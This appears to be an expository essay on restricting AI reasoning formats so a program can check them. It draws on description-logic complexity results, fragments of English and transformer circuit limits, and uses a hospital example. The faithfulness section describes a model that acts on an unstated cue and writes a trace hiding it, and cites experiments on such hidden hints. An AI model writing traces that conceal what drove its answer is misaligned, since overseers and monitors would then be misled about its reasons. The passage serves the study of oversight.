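# Restricting how AI systems reason so that their reasoning can be checked: evidence from description logics and language models

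## What it means to restrict a language so that inference can be checked

Description logics are formal languages for defining classes of things and the relations between them. Computer scientists have designed many of them since the mid-1980s. Each deliberately leaves out some kinds of statement, because the fewer kinds a language allows, the easier it is to write a program that always works out what follows from a set of statements. Language models raise a similar choice. A model can write out its reasoning in ordinary English before it answers, but no program can fully check the logic of unrestricted English. The people who oversee the model could instead require a narrower form of writing that a program can check, though the model might then reason less well.

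### Representation languages and what follows from them

A representation language is a notation for storing statements that a program treats as true. In *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Levesque and Brachman (1985) set two conditions for such a language. A person must be able to identify any stored sentence and say what would make it true, and the stored sentences must cause the program's behaviour. The sentences can be false, as in Levesque and Brachman's toy program for printing colours. It stores a sentence saying that the sky is yellow, and it still meets the conditions because that sentence is the reason it prints "yellow". The stored sentences together form the program's knowledge base.

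A sentence α follows from a knowledge base KB when α is true in every possible situation where all the sentences of KB are true. Logicians write this as $KB \models \alpha$.

Take an AI assistant in a hospital that must apply three rules to each patient:

- (A) the patient has a prescription that interacts with a recorded condition;
- (B) every prescription is on the approved list;
- (C) the patient has no recorded allergy.

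Rule A is a warning, while rules B and C must hold before an order goes through. Suppose a patient, Ana, has a prescription for ibuprofen and a diagnosis of kidney disease, and the hospital's drug list marks the two as interacting. It follows that rule A applies to Ana, even though nobody entered that in her record. Now suppose the record says only that Ana takes ibuprofen or naproxen, because the nurse did not note which. If both interact with kidney disease, rule A still applies, but a program has to consider both cases to infer this. An ordinary database table cannot represent the "or".

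A language's expressive power is the range of statements it can make. In practice, greater power mostly lets users leave details unspecified. Levesque and Brachman write that the power of a general logic determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be left unsaid". Users of a restricted language have to be definite, which makes their records easier to reason about.

### Concepts, roles and the three rules

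Description logics use names for single things (Ana), for classes, which they call concepts (Patient, Approved), and for relations between two things, which they call roles (*prescribed*, linking a patient to a drug). Constructors such as "some", "all" and "not" build larger concepts from these names. Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks (2012), in *A Description Logic Primer*, write "some" as ∃ and "all" as ∀, so ∃prescribed.Opioid is the class of everything with at least one opioid prescription. The central question about two concepts is whether one subsumes the other. Concept C subsumes concept D when every instance of D must be an instance of C. For example, "patient with some prescription" subsumes "patient with some opioid prescription". This can be inferred without checking any records, given only that opioid prescriptions are prescriptions.

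Rule B is simple to write as ∀prescribed.Approved, but two of its consequences are easy to miss. First, a patient with no prescriptions satisfies it, which Krötzsch and colleagues say people commonly forget. Second, a patient whose record lists three approved drugs does not provably satisfy it. Description logics make the open-world assumption, under which anything unstated may be true or false, so there could be a fourth, unapproved drug. To prove that the patient satisfies the rule, someone has to add a statement that the list is complete.

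Rule C has a related problem. "No allergy" is written ¬∃allergicTo.⊤, where ¬ means "not" and ⊤ is the class of everything, and an empty allergy field does not imply it. Levesque and Brachman use a university database to distinguish questions about the world, such as how many courses a department offers, from questions about the data, such as how many rows the table has. Read literally, "no *recorded* allergy" is about the data, and looking at the field is enough to check it. But a doctor probably wants to know whether the patient has an allergy. To conclude from an empty field that the patient has none, the hospital must assume that staff have recorded every allergy, which is a closed-world assumption.

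Rule A is harder than it looks. The concept ∃prescribed.∃interactsWith.Condition covers anyone whose drug interacts with some condition or other, including conditions that only other people have. The rule needs the drug and the condition to meet in the same patient. First-order logic, the standard general-purpose logic, manages this by using the variable $x$ twice:

$$\exists d\,\exists c\,\big(\text{prescribed}(x,d)\wedge\text{hasCondition}(x,c)\wedge\text{interactsWith}(d,c)\big)$$

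Concept expressions have no variables (Baader, McGuinness and colleagues, *The Description Logic Handbook*), and "some", "all" and "not" give no other way to require that a chain of relations lead back to the patient it started from. For one named patient, there is a workaround in the many description logics that allow a concept {ana} whose only instance is Ana. The expression {ana} ⊓ ∃prescribed.∃interactsWith.∃conditionOf.{ana}, where ⊓ means "and", describes Ana if she is prescribed something that interacts with one of her conditions. For patients in general, another component, such as a database query, has to do the matching.

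So three rules that a nurse would find simple are hard to express even in a fairly rich description logic. Smaller description logics can express even less. The language EL, for example, keeps "and" and "some" but drops "or", "not" and "all", so rules B and C cannot be written as concepts. Krötzsch and colleagues report that, with these restrictions, inference takes only polynomial time.

### Sound, complete, decidable, tractable

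A procedure for working out what follows is sound if it reports only what follows, and complete if it reports everything that follows. Early description-logic programs turned two concepts into graphs and tested whether one graph fitted inside the other. According to the *Handbook*, their "yes" answers were always right but their "no" answers were sometimes wrong, so the programs were sound but incomplete. The harm a wrong "no" causes depends on how the hospital phrases the question. If the assistant checks whether a harmful interaction follows, a wrong "no" means the patient gets the drug despite the interaction. If it checks whether it follows that the drug is safe, a wrong "no" only means that a pharmacist reviews a safe drug.

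A type of question is decidable if some procedure always halts with the right answer. Whether a conclusion follows from premises in first-order logic is not decidable. A program that searches systematically for a proof will find one if one exists, but if there is none, it may search forever. Levesque and Brachman observe that switching to English does not help as long as English can express what first-order logic can.

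The program could be given a time limit, after which it returns "unknown", but they call this a pseudo-solution. The answer arrives on time, but which questions get "unknown" then depends on the program and its resources, not only on what the sentences mean. A mathematician with an open problem may be happy to let a prover run for months. A robot that has to determine whether it is raining before it goes out can't wait that long, and the hospital assistant is more like the robot.

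Tractable questions are decidable in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes along these lines:

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time.
- co-NP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a certificate.
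- Exponential time contains the problems that some algorithm solves within 2 raised to a polynomial in the input size.

Removing "for every" and "there is" from first-order logic makes it decidable whether α follows, but the problem is still among the hardest in co-NP. A single counterexample shows that α does not follow, but no known kind of short certificate always exists when it does.

Whether P equals NP is still open, so calling such problems intractable relies on the widely held belief that they differ. The exponential-time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture, held that 3-SAT, the standard example of a hardest problem in NP, needs time $2^{cn}$ on $n$ variables for some constant $c>0$. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the new algorithm does not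 carry over to NP problems in general. The algorithm also doesn't change practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with the best bound is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

Small changes to a language can move a question from one of these classes to another. In *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, Brachman and Levesque (1984) called the computational difficulty of inference "perilously sensitive" to such changes. Baader, Horrocks and colleagues warn in *An Introduction to Description Logic* that combining two extensions can make a language undecidable even if each is harmless alone.

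### Reasoning traces and faithfulness

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and developers often have it write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before its answer. Overseers want to check traces to catch mistakes that the answer alone would hide, such as a skipped prescription. They also hope to catch a model that is answering for a bad reason. They often have a second model read the traces.

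The second use depends on the trace being faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a prompt with a definition from Jacovi and Goldberg and a warning to the model not to write something that isn't its real reasoning or leave out something that was causally important.

Suppose Ana's file contains a remark that the consultant is happy with the order. The model clears the order because of the remark, then writes a trace that mentions the approved list but not the remark. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models frequently followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. It also cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to reach its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes unfaithfulness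 as a shortcut from prompt to answer that bypasses the trace. One way to look for such a shortcut is to alter the trace. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several tests of this kind, including inserting an error and replacing the reasoning with meaningless tokens. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the written reasoning to produce it.

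Faithfulness and validity are separate properties. If all of Ana's drugs are on the approved list, the model's derivation of rule B is valid, and a logic checker should pass it. But the pass would not help an overseer find out whether the model defers to consultants. Restricting the language helps with validity much more directly than with faithfulness.

### What overseers can restrict

A reasoning format can limit a trace's syntax, its vocabulary or its permitted inferences.

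A language's syntax determines which lines are well formed. Some syntactic rules don't limit what the language can express. For example, if a format requires a field called "reason", the model can still put any English sentence in that field. Other syntactic rules remove whole kinds of statement, as when the description logic EL leaves "all" and "not" out of its grammar.

Vocabulary is the set of names a language can use. The hospital might allow only drug codes from its own list, which stops the model from inventing a drug but also from mentioning the herbal remedy Ana bought herself. A small vocabulary does not by itself make inference decidable. First-order logic with equality is decidable if the vocabulary contains only names for classes, but it becomes undecidable with even one relation between two things, and the hospital needs several.

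Permitted inferences are the steps a reasoner may take from one line to the next. Crawford and Kuipers (1990), in *ALL*, argue that once a language is as expressive as first-order logic, a sound and decidable system must either give up expressive power or settle for weaker inference. They chose weaker inference, with a logic that uses only facts reachable along set paths through the knowledge base. Their program at first fails to solve a puzzle about which of three men is the cashier, the manager and the teller of a bank. It succeeds after a user asks it some leading questions, such as how Brown could be the teller, who is an only child, if Brown has a sister. They proved that for every conclusion that follows from the knowledge base, there is some series of preliminary questions that lets the program reach it. But until someone asks the right questions, a user can infer very little from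 the program's failure to find a conclusion.

### What a checker can do

Suppose the assistant writes a trace for Ana and concludes that rule A does or does not apply. A program can check the trace in four ways, and "checkable" means something different in each.

| Check | What the program does | An error that can still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parse the trace | Tests whether each line fits the grammar | A well-formed line stating that ibuprofen is safe in kidney disease |
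| Audit its structure | Tests whether the trace has a line for every prescription and every rule | A line for every drug, one of them with the wrong verdict |
| Decide whether the conclusion follows | Works out the answer from the record, ignoring the steps in the trace | A drug missing from the record |
| Check a certificate | Tests each step of a proof against the permitted inferences and the record | A drug missing from the record, or a valid proof of the wrong statement |

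Parsing takes little compute and requires only a grammar. For an audit, someone has to list in advance the steps that a good trace must contain, which is feasible for three fixed rules but much less so for an open-ended diagnosis.

Description logics exist to make the third check possible. That check needs a decidable language, preferably a tractable one, and it makes the model's steps redundant because the program finds the answer itself. The model then only translates messy notes into formal statements, and a mistake in that translation carries over unchecked into the program's answer.

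A certificate checker does not search for a proof, so it can work even in a language where inference is undecidable. For rule A, the certificate is three lines: the prescription, the condition and the interaction between them. For rule B, it must cover every prescription and state that there are no others. A rejected certificate shows only that this proof is bad, since a valid one may still exist. The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis is a large example of certificate checking. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports a version that an internal model discovered, with a formalisation in Lean, a language in which software checks each step of a proof. The software does not check whether the formal statement is the one people intended. Szeider examined that separately for OpenAI's version and found that the Lean statement correctly expressed the intended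 result, with a somewhat weaker bound.

The four checks therefore require very different sacrifices. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in lecture slides on the tradeoff, listed "when is easy reasoning adequate" among the unanswered questions. For language models, the corresponding question is when the added checking justifies the loss of expressive power. If the hospital made its assistant reason in EL, it would get fast and complete answers about whatever the assistant could still express, but it would have to handle rules B and C some other way. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many errors the checks would catch, how much worse the assistant would reason, and whether a certificate or a monitor reading plain English could have caught the same errors without the restriction.

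## Proofs about description logics: which additions make inference expensive or impossible

Adding one constructor to a description logic that allows fast inference can leave it with no known inference algorithm that is always fast. Brachman and Levesque started the study of such effects in 1984 with two languages that differ by one constructor, and later researchers found many more cases. The proofs usually show why the added constructor makes inference harder.

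### Two languages one operator apart

The larger of the two languages, FL, has this grammar:

```
concept ::= atom | (AND concept ... concept) | (ALL role concept) | (SOME role)
role    ::= atom | (RESTR role concept)
```

The smaller language, FL-minus, leaves out RESTR, so all its roles are plain names. In both languages, (ALL prescribed approved) is the hospital's rule B, and (SOME prescribed) describes anyone with at least one prescription of any type. RESTR narrows a role, so (RESTR prescribed opioid) links a patient only to prescriptions that are opioids.

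In FL-minus, a program can test whether concept *a* subsumes concept *b* in three steps:

1. Remove nested ANDs, so that each concept is one flat list of parts.
2. Merge all the ALL parts that concern the same role.
3. For each part of *a*, look for a match in *b*. An atom or a SOME needs an identical part. A part (ALL r x) needs a part (ALL r y) where x subsumes y, which the program tests by running the same three steps on x and y.

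Take these two concepts:

```
a = (AND patient (ALL prescribed (AND generic approved)))
b = (AND adult (AND patient (ALL prescribed approved)) (ALL prescribed generic))
```

Step 1 removes the inner AND around "patient" in *b*. Step 2 merges the two statements about prescriptions, so *b* becomes (AND adult patient (ALL prescribed (AND approved generic))). In step 3, the program finds "patient" in *b*, then compares (AND generic approved) with (AND approved generic) and finds both atoms in the second. It returns "yes".

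If we now add (SOME prescribed) to *a*, nothing in *b* matches it, so the program returns "no". This is correct, because an adult patient with no prescriptions satisfies *b* but not the new *a*. Brachman and Levesque prove completeness by constructing a counterexample like this for every way step 3 can fail. They also show that the procedure takes quadratic time. If each concept is a list of 100 atoms, step 3 needs at most 10,000 comparisons.

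### Why role restriction forces reasoning by cases

The three steps work because each part of *a* needs only one part of *b* to support it. RESTR breaks this. Consider a patient who satisfies two conditions:

```
(ALL (RESTR prescribed (SOME sideEffect)) approved)
(ALL (RESTR prescribed (ALL sideEffect mild)) approved)
```

The first means that every prescribed drug with a side effect is approved. The second means that every prescribed drug whose side effects are all mild is approved. Together they imply rule B, that all the patient's drugs are approved, though neither does so alone. A drug with some side effect falls under the first, and a drug with none falls under the second, because "all its side effects are mild" is trivially true of it. FL has no word for "or" or "not", but RESTR puts a concept into the "if" part of a conditional, so a program has to consider both the case where the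 concept applies and the case where it does not.

Brachman and Levesque's hardness proof exploits this by translating formulas of propositional logic into FL concepts. A simplified version in hospital terms lets each drug stand for one row of a truth table. The letter *p* is true in the row if the drug has a side effect of type *p*, and false if it does not. The clause "*p* or not *q*" is false when *p* is false and *q* is true, and this concept describes the drugs that make it false:

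```
(AND (ALL (RESTR sideEffect p) X) (SOME (RESTR sideEffect q)))
```

X is a spare name for a type of side effect. If a drug has no X side effects, the first part means that it has no *p* side effects either, and the second means that it has a *q* side effect.

The proof translates a whole formula into a description of a patient for whom every prescribed drug is approved if it makes at least one clause false or has an X side effect. A prescribed drug can then be unapproved only if its row makes every clause true. So (ALL prescribed approved) subsumes this patient concept exactly when no row makes the formula true. A fast program for FL subsumption could therefore be used to recognise unsatisfiable formulas quickly, and recognising them is among the hardest problems in co-NP.

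For example, four clauses are enough to rule out every combination of two letters:

$$(p\vee q)\wedge(p\vee\neg q)\wedge(\neg p\vee q)\wedge(\neg p\vee\neg q)$$

Each clause excludes one of the four rows, so checking the subsumption row by row means looking at all four. With 20 letters there are 1,048,576 rows, and with 50 there are about $1.1\times10^{15}$. A computer that checks a billion rows a second would take 13 days to check every row for 50 letters and more than 36 years for 60. Good programs skip most rows on most formulas, but none is known to run in polynomial time on every formula.

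The 1984 paper states that FL subsumption is co-NP-complete, but its reduction shows only that the problem is at least that hard. Levesque and Brachman claimed only this in their 1985 revision. Nutt, Francesco Donini and two others later showed in *The Complexity of Concept Languages* that FL subsumption is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes, and it contains both NP and co-NP.

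Missing information makes the cases necessary. Levesque and Brachman give the example of a university database that lists two computer science courses, csc248 and csc373. If the list is complete, a program can find the number of courses by counting rows. Suppose someone adds that csc148 or csc149 (or both) is also a computer science course, and that csc373 is the only computer science course with an odd number. There must now be three courses, but a program has to rule out csc149 to find this out and can no longer just count rows. Likewise, if Ana's record is complete, a database query can evaluate rules A, B and C directly, however hard subsumption is in a language that can state them.

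### Definitions, counting and chains

People who write large knowledge bases define names and then use them in further definitions. Nebel, Helmert and Wölfl (2008), in *Principles of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, a set of lecture slides, show how much such definitions can hide:

$$C_1 \doteq \forall r.C_0\sqcap\forall s.C_0,\quad C_2\doteq\forall r.C_1\sqcap\forall s.C_1,\quad\ldots,\quad C_n\doteq\forall r.C_{n-1}\sqcap\forall s.C_{n-1}$$

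Each line mentions the previous concept twice, so if a program replaces every defined name with its definition, $C_{20}$ grows into an expression with more than a million copies of $C_0$. Another program might avoid writing this out, but Bernhard Nebel proved that no program can decide subsumption between defined concepts in polynomial time unless P equals NP, even in FL₀, a language with only "and" and "all". The proof turns each state of a simple string-reading machine into a defined concept, and each transition into an "all" restriction. Deciding subsumption then means checking whether one machine accepts every string that another accepts, which is hard because a single string can take many different paths through a machine.

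Schmidt-Schauss and Smolka (1991) were pessimistic. Brachman and Levesque had recommended giving up expressive power for tractability, but Nebel's result seemed to show that this wouldn't work, since even the weakest languages then under study became intractable once users could define names. Nebel and colleagues are less pessimistic in their slides, saying that bad cases are rare in practice and that the problem disappears if the length of the chains of definitions grows only with the logarithm of the terminology's size. With 128 definitions, that would mean chains about seven deep.

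Counting makes inference hard for a different reason. Suppose a patient has at least one morning drug and at least one evening drug, where both roles are narrower versions of *prescribed*. Every morning drug has at least three ingredients and every evening drug has at most two. No drug can be both, so the patient has at least two prescriptions, although nobody entered that number. With many such subroles, any two might be able to share a drug even when three cannot, so a program has to find the smallest number of drugs that fills every subrole. Nebel (1988), in *Computational Complexity of Terminological Reasoning in BACK*, proved that even deciding whether two drugs are enough is as hard as set splitting, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a set can be divided into two parts so that neither contains the whole of any subset on a given list. His proof refuted Peter Patel-Schneider's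 conjecture that inference was tractable in KANDOR, an early system with this kind of counting. Nebel also found that KANDOR gave wrong answers on concepts like those in the proof.

Chains of roles can make inference impossible to automate fully. KL-ONE, the system from which description logics descend, let users require that two chains of roles lead to the same things. For example, a user could describe patients whose treating doctors are exactly the people who ordered their drugs. Nebel and colleagues credit Manfred Schmidt-Schauss with a 1989 proof that subsumption is undecidable in a small part of KL-ONE that has only "and", "all", chained roles and this kind of equality. Equalities between chains can encode rules for replacing one string of symbols with another, and no procedure can always determine whether such rules turn one given string into another. According to the slides, people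 had hoped to find a complete algorithm for KL-ONE.

Many other role constructors keep a description logic decidable. First-order logic is decidable when formulas use only two variable names, even if they reuse them. The slides list constructors that translate into this two-variable logic, including "and", "or", "not", "some", "all" and the inverse of a role, so any description logic built from these alone is decidable. This argument doesn't cover chains of two roles, because they need a third variable for the individual in the middle.

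### What EL gains by giving up "all"

Schmidt-Schauss and Smolka were pessimistic because they assumed that even a minimal language must have "all". EL drops "all" and keeps a stronger form of "some", which can specify the type of thing, as in ∃prescribed.Opioid. Deciding subsumption in EL still takes polynomial time with definitions, and even with general axioms, which are statements of the form C ⊑ D ("every C is a D") where C and D can be any concepts.

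Suppose the hospital has four general axioms:

- PostOp ⊑ ∃prescribed.Morphine
- Morphine ⊑ ∃causes.Drowsiness
- ∃causes.Drowsiness ⊑ Sedative
- ∃prescribed.Sedative ⊑ NeedsObservation

To find out whether every post-operative patient needs observation, a program builds a single small model, which logicians call a canonical model. It starts with one object for each class name and labels each object with its own name. The first axiom adds a *prescribed* link from the PostOp object to the Morphine object, and the second adds a *causes* link from Morphine to Drowsiness. The third puts the label Sedative on the Morphine object. The fourth puts NeedsObservation on the PostOp object, and then no axiom adds anything further. The PostOp object has the label NeedsObservation, so the conclusion follows. If the label had been missing, the model would have been a counterexample, because the program adds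 only what the axioms force.

The process must end soon, because every step adds at least one label or link, and with 1,000 names and 20 roles there can be at most a million labels and 20 million links. The program also never has to try alternatives, because EL has no "or". It needs only one Morphine object, however many types of patient take morphine.

"All" makes this sharing impossible. Suppose chronic-pain patients also take morphine, and the hospital adds PostOp ⊑ ∀prescribed.Injected. The shared object would get the label Injected, and the program would wrongly conclude that chronic-pain patients receive injected morphine too. To avoid this, the program needs separate objects for morphine in different circumstances, possibly one for every combination of labels. With 30 labels, there are more than a billion combinations. *Reasoning in ELH w.r.t. General Concept Inclusion Axioms* cites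 a proof that subsumption with general axioms is complete for exponential time in a language with only "and", "some" and "all".

Inverse roles have the same effect. The axiom ∃prescribed⁻.PostOp ⊑ Injected, where prescribed⁻ runs from a drug to its patient, means that anything prescribed to a post-operative patient is injected. This is equivalent to the "all" statement, and reasoning in EL with inverse roles and general axioms is also complete for exponential time.

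### ALC and SROIQ

Schmidt-Schauss and Smolka introduced ALC, which has "and", "or", "not", "some" and "all". A short ALC concept can require a tree-shaped model of exponential size, for example by requiring two different successors for every object down to some depth. A program can still examine the tree one branch at a time and reuse its memory, so subsumption in ALC is only PSPACE-complete. With general axioms, a branch can run through exponentially many combinations of labels before it repeats one, and subsumption becomes EXPTIME-complete.

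SROIQ is a much larger logic that extends ALC with counting, inverse roles, names for individuals and axioms about chains of roles, among other things. It is the logic of OWL 2, the current version of OWL. *Classical Algorithms for Reasoning and Explanation in Description Logics*, by Glimm and Kazakov, presents the foundations of that language to students. Yevgeny Kazakov proved in 2008 that checking whether a set of SROIQ statements is consistent is complete for nondeterministic doubly exponential time. The class covers problems solvable in time of the order of 2 to the power of an exponential, on an idealised machine that always guesses right. For example, $2^{2^n}$ grows from about four billion at $n=5$ to about $3.4\times10^{38}$ at $n=7$.

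SROIQ is decidable only because its designers limited how chains interact with other constructors. For instance, users can write an axiom that makes a role follow from a chain of other roles, but they cannot then count that role's links or require it to link something to itself. The ban on self-links rules out a neat way to state rule A, as a chain that leads from a patient through a drug and a condition back to the same patient.

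### The three hospital rules in each language

Some of the tractable languages cope with the rules better than the larger ones. The slides of Nebel and colleagues report two languages, due to Donini and others, in which subsumption takes polynomial time and which are maximal, meaning that no further constructor can join them without destroying this property. One extends FL-minus with inverse roles, chains of roles (written ∘) and the intersection of two roles. It can state rule A for patients in general, which "some", "all" and "not" cannot do:

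$$\exists(\text{hasCondition}\sqcap(\text{prescribed}\circ\text{interactsWith}))$$

This describes patients who have a condition that can also be reached from the patient through a prescribed drug. Donini's other language has "all", inverse roles, "not" before simple names, and number limits. It can state rule C as "at most zero allergies".

| Language | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Difficulty of inference |
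| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FL-minus | no | yes | no | quadratic |
| FL | no | yes | no | PSPACE-complete |
| FL-minus with inverse roles, chains and intersections | yes | yes | no | polynomial |
| "And", "all", number limits, inverse roles, "not" on names | no | yes | yes | polynomial |
| EL | no | no | no | polynomial, even with general axioms |
| ALC | no | yes | yes | PSPACE-complete; exponential time with general axioms |
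| SROIQ | for one named patient at a time | yes | yes | nondeterministic doubly exponential time |
| First-order logic | yes | yes | yes | undecidable |

The table's figures are for subsumption without definitions or axioms, except in the rows that mention axioms and in the last two rows, which concern whole sets of statements. Donini's two languages are maximal, so merging them would lose the guarantee that inference takes polynomial time. But the hospital could use one language for rule A and the other for rules B and C, as long as no conclusion depends on statements from both. Adding definitions to either language would also lose the guarantee, because both contain the "and" and "all" of FL₀.

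### Equal expressive power at different cost

Baader (1990) showed in *A Formal Definition for the Expressive Power of Knowledge Representation Languages* that the complexity of inference in a language does not measure the language's expressive power. Under his definition, one set of statements expresses another if the two have the same models after a suitable renaming, ignoring any auxiliary names that the translation introduces. One language can be expressed by another if every set of statements in the first is expressed by some set in the second.

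FL₀ has the same expressive power in this sense with or without definitions, since replacing defined names with their definitions does not change the models. Yet subsumption is co-NP-complete with definitions and takes quadratic time without them. The explanation, which Baader calls rather trivial, is that complexity is measured relative to the length of the input, and replacing the names can make the input exponentially longer. Users of FL₀ who do without definitions therefore give up brevity. Baader writes that the tradeoff is sometimes between "convenience and computational tractability".

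He also proved that removing a word from a language does not always remove what the word expressed. For example, a language with number limits does not need "not" in front of undefined names. One can invent a role, then write "at least one" of it to stand for "opioid" and "at most zero" of it to stand for "not opioid". A reasoning format that bans "not" but lets a model count may therefore be as expressive, and as hard to check, as one that allows both.

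### Weakening the semantics instead of the language

Patel-Schneider proposed keeping an expressive language and changing what follows from its statements. His semantics has four truth values instead of ordinary logic's two, so a statement can be true, false, both or neither. He found a subsumption algorithm that is complete and tractable under this semantics for quite expressive languages. Everything the algorithm derives is also valid in ordinary logic, so someone who prefers the ordinary semantics can treat it as a sound but incomplete procedure and know precisely what it leaves out.

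However, the four-valued semantics leaves out some very simple inferences. Nebel mentions ones similar to the law of excluded middle and to modus ponens, the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". The earlier argument about side effects used excluded middle because it relied on every drug either having a side effect or having none, which a four-valued reasoner can't assume. Nebel saw a choice between a weak semantics that misses conclusions people would take for granted and an incomplete program for the ordinary semantics that misses conclusions people would hardly expect. He thought the incomplete program was often better for applications such as generating text, although the only way to describe what it infers is to describe how it works.

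At least one description-logic system in use, CLASSIC, also relied on a special semantics. *Decidable Reasoning in Terminological KR Systems* notes that CLASSIC was complete only under a non-standard interpretation of statements about individuals, and that complete inference under the standard one is co-NP-hard. A special semantics risks misleading overseers, because a doctor who reads "the safety of this order does not follow" will assume the ordinary meaning of "follow".

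### The same analysis for English sentences

Ian Pratt-Hartmann, partly with Allan Third, applied this method to English. He defined small fragments of the language by the grammatical constructions they allow, translated their sentences into logic, and determined how hard it is to work out what follows from a set of those sentences.

| What the fragment allows | Example | Difficulty of inference |
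| --- | --- | --- |
| "Every", "some" and "no" with class nouns | Every opioid is a sedative | polynomial |
| The same with transitive verbs | Every surgeon prescribes some opioid | polynomial |
| Class nouns with relative clauses, but no transitive verbs | Every sedative that is not an opioid is a barbiturate | co-NP-complete |
| Relative clauses and transitive verbs | Every nurse who checks some opioid is a specialist | complete for exponential time |
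| The same with pronouns that must refer to the nearest permitted noun | Every surgeon who employs a nurse trusts every doctor who admires him | complete for nondeterministic exponential time (for checking that a set of sentences is consistent) |
| The same with pronouns that can refer to any suitable noun | Some patient who has a condition takes a drug that interacts with it | undecidable |

The causes are familiar from description logics. The third example means that every sedative is an opioid or a barbiturate, so the relative clause introduces an "or", which requires reasoning by cases. In the fifth, "him" has to refer to the surgeon, and two variables are enough to translate such sentences. In the last example, the hospital's rule A, "it" refers to the condition, which is not the nearest permitted noun, and the translation needs a third variable.

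These results mean that asking a model for simple English, with short words and short sentences, does not by itmake its traces easier to check. Banning relative clauses and pronouns would help, but the model would then need other ways to say many ordinary things. For example, "Every drug that Ana takes is approved" contains a relative clause. "Ana takes no unapproved drug" avoids it by treating "unapproved drug" as a single noun, but someone then has to state separately how unapproved drugs relate to approved ones.

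### Which lower bounds are certain, and what the refuted hypothesis changes

Some of these lower bounds depend on unproved assumptions. Co-NP-complete problems, such as subsumption in FL₀ with definitions, would have polynomial-time algorithms if P equalled NP. The lower bounds for PSPACE-complete problems, such as subsumption in FL and in plain ALC, depend on the weaker assumption that P differs from PSPACE.

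Other bounds hold unconditionally. Theorists proved in the 1960s that some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time algorithm, and these include every problem that is complete for exponential time. So no polynomial-time algorithm exists for reasoning in ALC with general axioms, in EL with general axioms and either "all" or inverse roles, or in SROIQ. The undecidability results for KL-ONE and first-order logic are also unconditional.

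The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026 affects neither group, since P may still differ from NP. It does remove support for stronger claims that relied on the hypothesis, such as the claim that FL subsumption needs exponential time. Brachman and Levesque's translation turns a 3-SAT formula into an FL concept of roughly proportional length, so if 3-SAT had needed time $2^{cn}$, FL subsumption would have needed exponential time too. FL subsumption could still need exponential time, but researchers can no longer cite the hypothesis as a reason to believe this.

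The new algorithm also does not provide a faster way to decide subsumption in general. As Fortnow notes, it does not carry over to all NP problems. One reason is that translating another problem into 3-SAT can make it longer. If an input of length $n$ becomes a formula with $n^2$ variables, an algorithm that runs faster than $2^{cn^2}$ for every constant $c>0$ may still be slower than trying all $2^n$ possibilities in the original problem. Subexponential running times can also be impractical. At $n=10{,}000$, for example, $2^{\sqrt n}$ is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

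### What worst-case proofs cannot show

These results all concern the hardest inputs of each length and don't show how often such inputs occur. Levesque and Brachman conceded that a robot might do all right on average, but said that nobody seemed able to say what an average case was. They thought it irresponsible to offer a general inference service if one can only say that "by and large it will probably work satisfactorily".

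By 2008, however, most researchers were working on complete algorithms for expressive languages, according to Nebel and colleagues, having found that the concepts people actually write in ALC are usually easy to reason about. Complexity proofs cannot settle this disagreement, because it depends on how description logics have performed in practice.

The bounds also apply only to programs that must answer every question themselves. They do not limit a program that only checks certificates, but finding the proof is still hard, and the proof can be long. Unless NP equals co-NP, some true FL subsumptions have no certificate of polynomial length, so a model that found the right answer could not always write a short proof of it.

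## Proofs about language models: what an output grammar takes away

An output grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings of tokens a model may write. Developers enforce it by constrained decoding, in which a program blocks every token that would break the rules at each step. If the grammar allows only "yes" and "no", the model must work out its answer while producing a single token. Proofs from complexity theory indicate that a model restricted in this way can solve far fewer problems than one that may write out its steps first.

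### Why a model that answers at once computes so little

Suppose the hospital lists which wards send patients directly to which others:

A→C, A→E, C→F, F→B, B→D, G→D

A patient admitted to ward A can end up in ward D by way of wards C, F and B. Deciding whether a chain of links like this leads from one point to another is the problem of graph reachability.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, all positions in the text gather information from other positions at the same time, through a mechanism called attention. After the last layer, the model outputs one token. A longer list of wards adds computation to each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of operations the model can do in sequence before it outputs a token stays the same.

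*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) turned this observation into a theorem about circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. For example, a gate that tests for "at most three" outputs 0 on 110011, which has four ones. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve when their size grows polynomially with the input and their depth stays constant.

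The theorem assumes that for an input of n tokens, each number inside the transformer is stored in a number of bits proportional to log n, which is enough to point to any position in the text. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) outline the usual argument in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Each layer translates into a circuit of constant depth, with threshold gates to compute the averages that attention takes over many positions. A fixed number of layers therefore also gives a circuit of constant depth, so a transformer that answers in one token can solve only problems in TC⁰.

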